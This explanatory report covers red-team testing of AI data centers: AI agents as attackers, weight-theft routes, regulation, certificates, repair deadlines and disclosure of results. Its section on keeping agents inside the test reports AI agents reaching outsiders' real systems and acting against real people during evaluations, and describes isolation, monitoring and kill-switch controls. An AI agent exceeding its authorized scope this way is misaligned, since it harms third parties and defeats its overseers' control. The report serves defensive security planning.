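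Safeguards and monitoring still hinder criminals who use the leading companies' models, but they don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 performed well below the best closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But open models trail by only four to six months, according to Help Net Security, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A site that opens in 2027 should plan for ordinary criminals with that ability, and its testers should include an agent among the attackers they imitate.

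### Badges, chips and bribes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, 15 of which target buildings, suppliers or people. An agent can help prepare some of these attacks. It could find out which firm maintains the chillers and write a convincing work order, but someone still has to present the order to the guard at the gate. It also can't tell the owner whether inspectors would notice an altered memory module, or whether a researcher in debt would report an offer of money.

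Cooling and power controls fall in between. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower shows that agents can attack simulated industrial equipment, but an owner can't let an agent experiment on a working plant. The right place for that is a bench copy, where a mistaken command could destroy a pump without interrupting a training run.

Because automated tests cost less than human ones, companies could have agents search the network for weaknesses all year and have human testers concentrate on doors, deliveries, staff and the plant room. This would be a better use of the savings than replacing the human test, which companies may be tempted to do.

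### Do states gain just as much?

Agents give a company some of the labor it lacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of about $11 an hour. At that rate, Larch could run 100 agents throughout its 14-week attack for about $2.6 million. Running 1,000 agents nonstop for two years, to match the headcount of an OC5 operation, would cost about $190 million, which the largest AI companies could pay.

But agents aren't interchangeable with a state's specialists, and states have agents too. According to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and has about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site to adapt it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organizations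 in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and argues in the same document for more spending on them, so its account needs confirmation.

A leading AI company can use its strongest model before anyone outside can. It can also give its agents source code, network diagrams and as many attempts as they need, while a foreign state must avoid detection and work with incomplete information. For software flaws, AI therefore probably narrows the gap between the company's testers and state attackers, provided the company fixes what it finds before rivals catch up. The company's head start lasts months, but it ends immediately if the state steals the model.

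For everything else, AI leaves the gap about the same or widens it. A state can use agents to exploit access it already has, such as a tapped cable or a recruited employee. The company can't find that access by running more attacks on its own network.

### Keeping the agents inside the test

Agents can also do harm that their operators never intended. IBM describes how agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outsiders' real computer systems during security evaluations in 2026. AISI had its own incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

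Human testers know that they are authorized to test only the client's network. An agent may not be able to tell where that network ends, because good test ranges imitate real systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic reported that its latest model stopped once it recognized that it was on the real internet. That is encouraging, but containment shouldn't depend on the agent's judgment.

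Isolation has to be physical or enforced by separate equipment, and someone has to check it. Before each run at Larch, a computer inside the range tries to contact an outside server that the control group owns, and the agents start only if the attempt fails. Zero Energy shows why one barrier isn't enough. AISI's reviewers missed the router mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, but AISI had also turned off internet access, so the agents gained only an easier start.

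Testers have to monitor agents during the run. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 past runs, and the earliest incident took place in April, about three months before the company disclosed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nobody can read everything 100 agents write, so alarms have to be automatic. Larch records all traffic on a machine the agents can't reach, and any attempt to contact an unlisted address pauses the run and alerts a member of the control group.

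Staff must be able to stop a test without relying on the network under attack. An agent that controls a domain may also control the administrator accounts that staff would use to shut it down. Larch therefore runs its agents on separate servers, with a manual power switch and a timer that ends the run unless a person renews it every hour. The switch stops all the agents at once, because one left running could restart the others' work. The control group tests the switch on a harmless program before the first attack.

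A sudden stop on a live system could leave a change half finished, so Larch's agents may look for a route there but need a tester's approval before they alter anything. On these systems, a gateway also blocks every address outside the written scope. These limits make the agents slower and less like a real attacker, but they are reasonable on a network that is training a model.

The company also has to decide whose model to use. An agent's transcripts reveal the site's weaknesses, and an AI company that rents a competitor's model would be sending those transcripts to the competitor. It can also lose access to a rented model. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable Mythos for all its customers, and the restrictions also cut off AISI. Larch runs its agents on its own hardware, keeps a second model ready and guards the transcripts as closely as the weights.

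## Who requires such tests, and who checks that flaws are fixed?

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to require an AI data center to undergo a red-team test like the ones DORA requires of banks. The EU comes closest, because many data center operators there must run security tests, though they can choose what kind. Elsewhere, a site's owner and its customers mostly decide whether anyone attacks the site to check its defenses.

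| Rule or commitment | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require adversarial tests of a data center? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Policy, without the promised standards as of June | No |
| US defense act for fiscal 2026 | Law, directed at the Defense Department | No, though later contracts might |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise by six companies | No, it concerns models |
| UK critical infrastructure designation | In effect since 2024 | No |
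| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament on November 24 | Apparently not, though later codes might |
| UK Data Centre Covenant | Voluntary, rewarded with government support | Not specified |
| EU NIS2 directive and its 2024 regulation | Law | Security tests, of a kind the operator chooses |

### Plans in Washington

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank, says nobody had produced them by June 2026. NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft a month later, but it analyzes threats and sets no requirements for companies.

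Congress has mostly given instructions to government departments. Section 1543 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 orders a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write physical and cyber security requirements for contractors that develop or host AI for it. These requirements could eventually put red-team tests into contracts, but only for companies that sell to the department. The intelligence act that passed with the defense act requires the NSA to write guidance on AI security, which companies do not have to follow.

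The federal government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with an agency that manages its risks, and data centers are not one of them. As a result, the American Security Project found, no agency is responsible for studying new threats to data centers or leading the response to attacks on them. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Owners rarely report physical intrusions, because they don't have to.

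The think tank wants data centers to become the 17th sector. That would give the industry an agency to deal with, but it wouldn't automatically create a duty to test. Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and more than two years later Parliament was still debating the law that would regulate their cybersecurity.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

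Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which run some of the world's largest data centers, did not sign it.

The companies have since agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

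These controls concern how models behave. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies promise to monitor what their models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. The auditor assesses whether the controls and monitoring work. Published accounts of the accord don't mention fences, cooling plants or the servers that store model weights. A company could ask its auditor to examine those too, but it could apparently meet every deadline without doing so.

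### Britain's unfinished law

Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centers as essential services, alongside power and water companies. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill would cover sites of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own computing. A 100-megawatt training site like Larch would qualify. The definition includes power, cooling and building security as well as computers. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would enforce the rules.

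The bill was not yet law on November 24, 2026, when the House of Commons voted 260 to 98 to reject one of the House of Lords' changes, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). There appears to be no report of its final approval since. In its briefing *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expects operators' duties to begin some time after approval, once further legislation and new codes of practice are in place.

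Those codes will matter most for testing. The regulations that the bill extends require "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and an operator could argue that an annual scan is proportionate. *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure*, an earlier UK government consultation, had a chapter on standards, assurance and testing. Ofcom could copy much of what it needs from CBEST.

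The government could ask operators for a red-team test now, without waiting for the bill. In October 2026 it published a Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary set of criteria for new projects (Clark, *Data centres*, 2026). Projects that the government considers strategic can get help with a faster grid connection if they meet the criteria. These include security requirements, such as sharing information with the NCSC and meeting "above-baseline cyber standards" (Legal 500, *Power For A Promise*, 2026). Developers can wait years for power, so many would probably accept a red-team test in return for an earlier connection.

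### In the EU, the operator picks the test

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers companies that provide data center services. Its Article 21 requires them to manage their security risks and to have procedures for assessing whether their measures work. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 also requires data center and cloud companies to carry out security tests, record the results and act on critical findings. But each operator decides the type, scope and frequency of its tests based on its own risk assessment, so a company that believes spies aren't interested in it can choose a scan instead of a penetration test.

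NIS2's definition of a data center service also excludes a site that a company owns and runs solely for its own use. An AI company's private training site could therefore fall outside these rules, while a less sensitive building that rents space to shops and hospitals falls within them. The AI Act fills part of this gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models adversarially and to provide "adequate" cybersecurity protection for both the models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not require adversarial testing of that infrastructure.

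A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud services into four assurance levels. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, two members of the European Parliament suggested on November 12 that private companies in critical sectors should have to decide whether their most important work needs one of the upper three levels. This requirement could make customers more demanding, but it is only a draft.

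Singapore has moved faster than Britain. In October 2026 its parliament passed a law requiring licenses for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of local turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The licenses cover physical security and recovery from fires, floods and power cuts. The article doesn't mention adversarial tests, so even under this stricter regime, operators may be free to decide whether to run them.

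### What a certificate proves

With so little law, customers tend to rely on certificates. Three are especially common:

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Attack tests required |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the controls a company describes are well designed and, in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over a period of months | None, though the criteria mention penetration tests as one way for a company to check itself |
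| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for identifying and managing security risks | None by name; the company chooses its controls according to its own risk assessment |
| FedRAMP, for cloud services used by US federal agencies | Whether the service meets a government list of controls | Yearly penetration tests at the moderate and high levels, and red-team exercises under the Revision 5 rules |

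Suppose Larch applies for a SOC 2 report and states that a manager approves every contractor's account. The auditor picks 25 accounts, finds 25 approvals and reports that the control works. The control does work as described, but Larch's testers have shown that a contractor with a properly approved account can alter training data. The auditor checked that Larch follows its stated procedure, but nobody checked whether the procedure would stop a saboteur.

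Companies also influence what a certificate covers. An AI company could get one for the service that answers customers' questions and leave out the cluster where it trains the next model. FedRAMP has the strongest testing rules of the three, but they apply to the cloud service that agencies use, which may share no equipment with the training site.

None of the three standards requires testers to match a particular grade of attacker. A typical certification test might employ two people for two weeks, or about 0.08 person-years. An OC4 operation, as RAND defines it, involves 100 person-years, about 1,300 times as much. Even a strict assessor would have trouble judging an AI site by these standards. The Foundation for American Innovation found that they don't identify weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and that they are written as if companies could inspect traffic at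 points that don't exist in the fast links between AI chips. As a stopgap, the foundation suggests that companies start with NIST's list of controls for high-impact systems and document where a training cluster needs something different.

Barnett and Wilson, of the security consultancy Toro Solutions, write that a site can do well against a recognized framework and still look very different to someone searching for a way in. Their firm sells tests that search for one, but CISA's tests support their claim. One CISA team took over the network of an operator that had mature security and regular penetration tests.

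Certification still helps catch the unpatched servers and shared passwords that bank testers keep finding, but it can't replace a red-team test. An AI company that rents a whole building has enough bargaining power to ask its landlord for more than a certificate. The lease could give the company the right to test the guards and the cooling controls, read the landlord's own test reports, and insist on repairs by a fixed date.

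### Following one flaw to its repair

A test improves security only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. Gekker and colleagues want the specification for a red-team test to set deadlines for fixing flaws based on their severity, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones. They also want testers to return and check that each fix works.

At Larch, the control group gives an urgent rating to the flaw that let a contractor's account add the marked record, because an attacker with that access could corrupt a model without anyone noticing. The standard 0-to-10 scale that many companies use to grade software flaws doesn't suit this problem, because the software did exactly what its settings allowed.

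The head of cluster operations becomes responsible for the repair because she, not the security team, controls the permissions. That afternoon she removes editing rights from all but 12 contractors and has a second person approve each of their changes. Her staff also compare the real training data with digital fingerprints taken when it arrived, in case someone else had found the flaw first. Companies can easily forget this step in the rush to fix the flaw.

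In the second week, a tester who wasn't on the original team tries again. The contractor's account no longer works. But a program that imports new files every night has its own account and accepts anything left in a certain shared folder, so the marked record gets in again. If Larch had retested only the contractor's account, it would have recorded the flaw as fixed.

She could repair the import program in a day, but she discovers that six programs can write to the training data, each with its own rules, so repairing one would leave the other five unchanged. She decides to send every change through a single service that refuses anything without a recorded approval. The service takes four months to build. Until it is ready, a nightly check reports any unapproved change, and every month testers try to get an unapproved record past that check.

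Gekker and colleagues call for criteria for when to redesign, but leave others to write them. A company could reasonably redesign if the same cause reappears at the retest, if many systems share it, or if the patch works only when busy people remember to do something. A redesign can introduce new flaws, so it needs a test too.

### When two weeks is too short, or too long

Some repairs require stopping the cluster. If a firmware update takes all of Larch's chips out of use for six hours, it costs $900,000, at $150,000 an hour. The company might prefer to wait five weeks for planned maintenance. That is sensible if it has an interim protection in place within the two-week deadline and the testers have tried to get around it. Otherwise, the company should meet the deadline and pay for the outage.

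Two weeks is much too long to leave a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, and the NCSC's advice to patch within hours is better. Many organizations would struggle to meet even the two-week deadline, as CISA's test of a federal agency showed.

Testers also report weaknesses they found but couldn't exploit. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to address these too, because a team with more time might have succeeded. Larch, for example, should assume that the shutdown command from the plant room works until a bench test shows otherwise.

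Managers sometimes decide to leave a flaw unfixed, as they did with the outdated server where CISA's testers found a back door. An executive who accepts such a risk should sign for it, and the acceptance should expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that someone has to reconsider the flaw.

Someone other than the person who made a repair should confirm that it is finished. A review of completed paperwork would not have caught the missing fixes that OpenAI found on its machines. Outside a regulated industry, a company can ignore its own deadlines. The White House Accord calls for board committees to make sure that their companies fix the problems auditors find. A company could also give its committee the red team's list of overdue repairs, though the accord doesn't require it.

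### Who should see the results?

Publishing a report that names a weak door and the product that controls it would help a burglar. But if only the company sees the report, nobody else can tell whether the test was serious or whether the company made the repairs.

| Approach | Who can check on the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Its own staff and testers | Executives can shelve a bad report |
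| A confidential copy for a regulator | Officials with the skill to read it | The public has to trust the officials, and spies may go after the copies |
| A published summary | Customers, researchers and the press | The company can leave out what embarrasses it |

Full secrecy makes sense for the weeks between finding a flaw and fixing it. It is harder to defend after that, except for flaws that take years to remove, such as dependence on a part with a long back-order. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies should not be able to use trade secrets to limit an assessment of a high-risk system. They suggest using assessors with security clearances, strict rules for handling data, and tiers of disclosure that give different readers different amounts of detail.

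British bank regulators combine the second and third approaches, but it would be harder to keep their yearly reviews anonymous if they covered AI companies. Britain has hundreds of financial firms, whereas only six companies signed the accord, and a remark about the type of chip or the location of a site could identify one of them. To protect anonymity, a regulator might have to wait several years and combine many tests, and by then the lessons would be old.

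Each company could instead publish a short summary of its own test. The summary could state who the testers were, how long they had, what access they started with, which methods the company banned and which parts of the site it left out. It could also state which objectives the testers reached, how long the defenders took to notice, and how many urgent flaws remained open after two weeks. None of this would show an attacker where to break in. The NRC similarly tells Congress how many mock attacks on nuclear plants succeed without explaining how they succeed.

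A company might publish summaries of only the tests that went well. If it runs six independent tests a year, each with an even chance of going well, the chance that at least one goes well is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%, so a company with mediocre defenses will nearly always have a success to announce. To prevent this, a company could register each test's date, scope and objectives with an outsider before it begins. Readers would then know how many tests it hadn't reported.

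The best arrangement is probably for the company to publish a summary and let an outsider read the full report on its premises. The outsider can then check that the summary is fair without any file leaving the building. In Britain, the outsider could come from Ofcom once the bill takes effect. The United States has no regulator for this job, and the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic have other assignments, so an American company would have to invite someone.

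### Testers whom the company pays

The company being tested usually picks the testing firm, agrees on the scope, pays the bill and often comments on a draft of the report, no matter who will read it. This gives a firm that wants more work a reason to soften its wording. A company that wants an easy test can also look for a cheaper firm.

The accord has the same weakness. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a testing method, and the companies themselves will meet to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, argues that the accord needs rules so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain from such rules, since Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and the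 other writer works as an auditor. Their concern is still reasonable, because a customer who sees only a certificate can't tell whether the audit was careful.

Financial auditing went through this after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. Gekker and colleagues suggest similar protections for AI security:

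- approve elite testing firms in advance
- change assessors regularly
- keep auditing separate from advice
- let governments make spot checks
- have outsiders review the quality of assessments

A rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley might force SpecterOps, for example, to give up either its tests of OpenAI's infrastructure or its work on training material. That would make its findings more credible, but few firms have the skills to attack an AI cluster, and each exclusion leaves AI companies with fewer testers to choose from. If only three firms are suitable, it may be better to allow the other work and disclose it publicly, so that readers can consider it when judging the findings.

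Having an independent body choose the testers would do more than changing who pays them. The company could pay into a fund, and the body could pick the firm from an approved list and set the minimum scope. The company would still need to approve the rules of engagement, because it knows what could cause an outage. It should have to give a written reason for each method it forbids, and the summary should list them. The testers should also give their first draft to the independent body, so that anyone entitled to read the final report can see what the company asked them to change.

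Owners can also check how thorough a penetration test is by planting harmless flaws, much as Larch's testers hid dummy checkpoints, and counting how many the testers report. This doesn't work for a red team, which needs only one way in, so it has no reason to look for the rest. The independent body would have to judge a red team by its log of attempts, including how many routes it tried before giving up.
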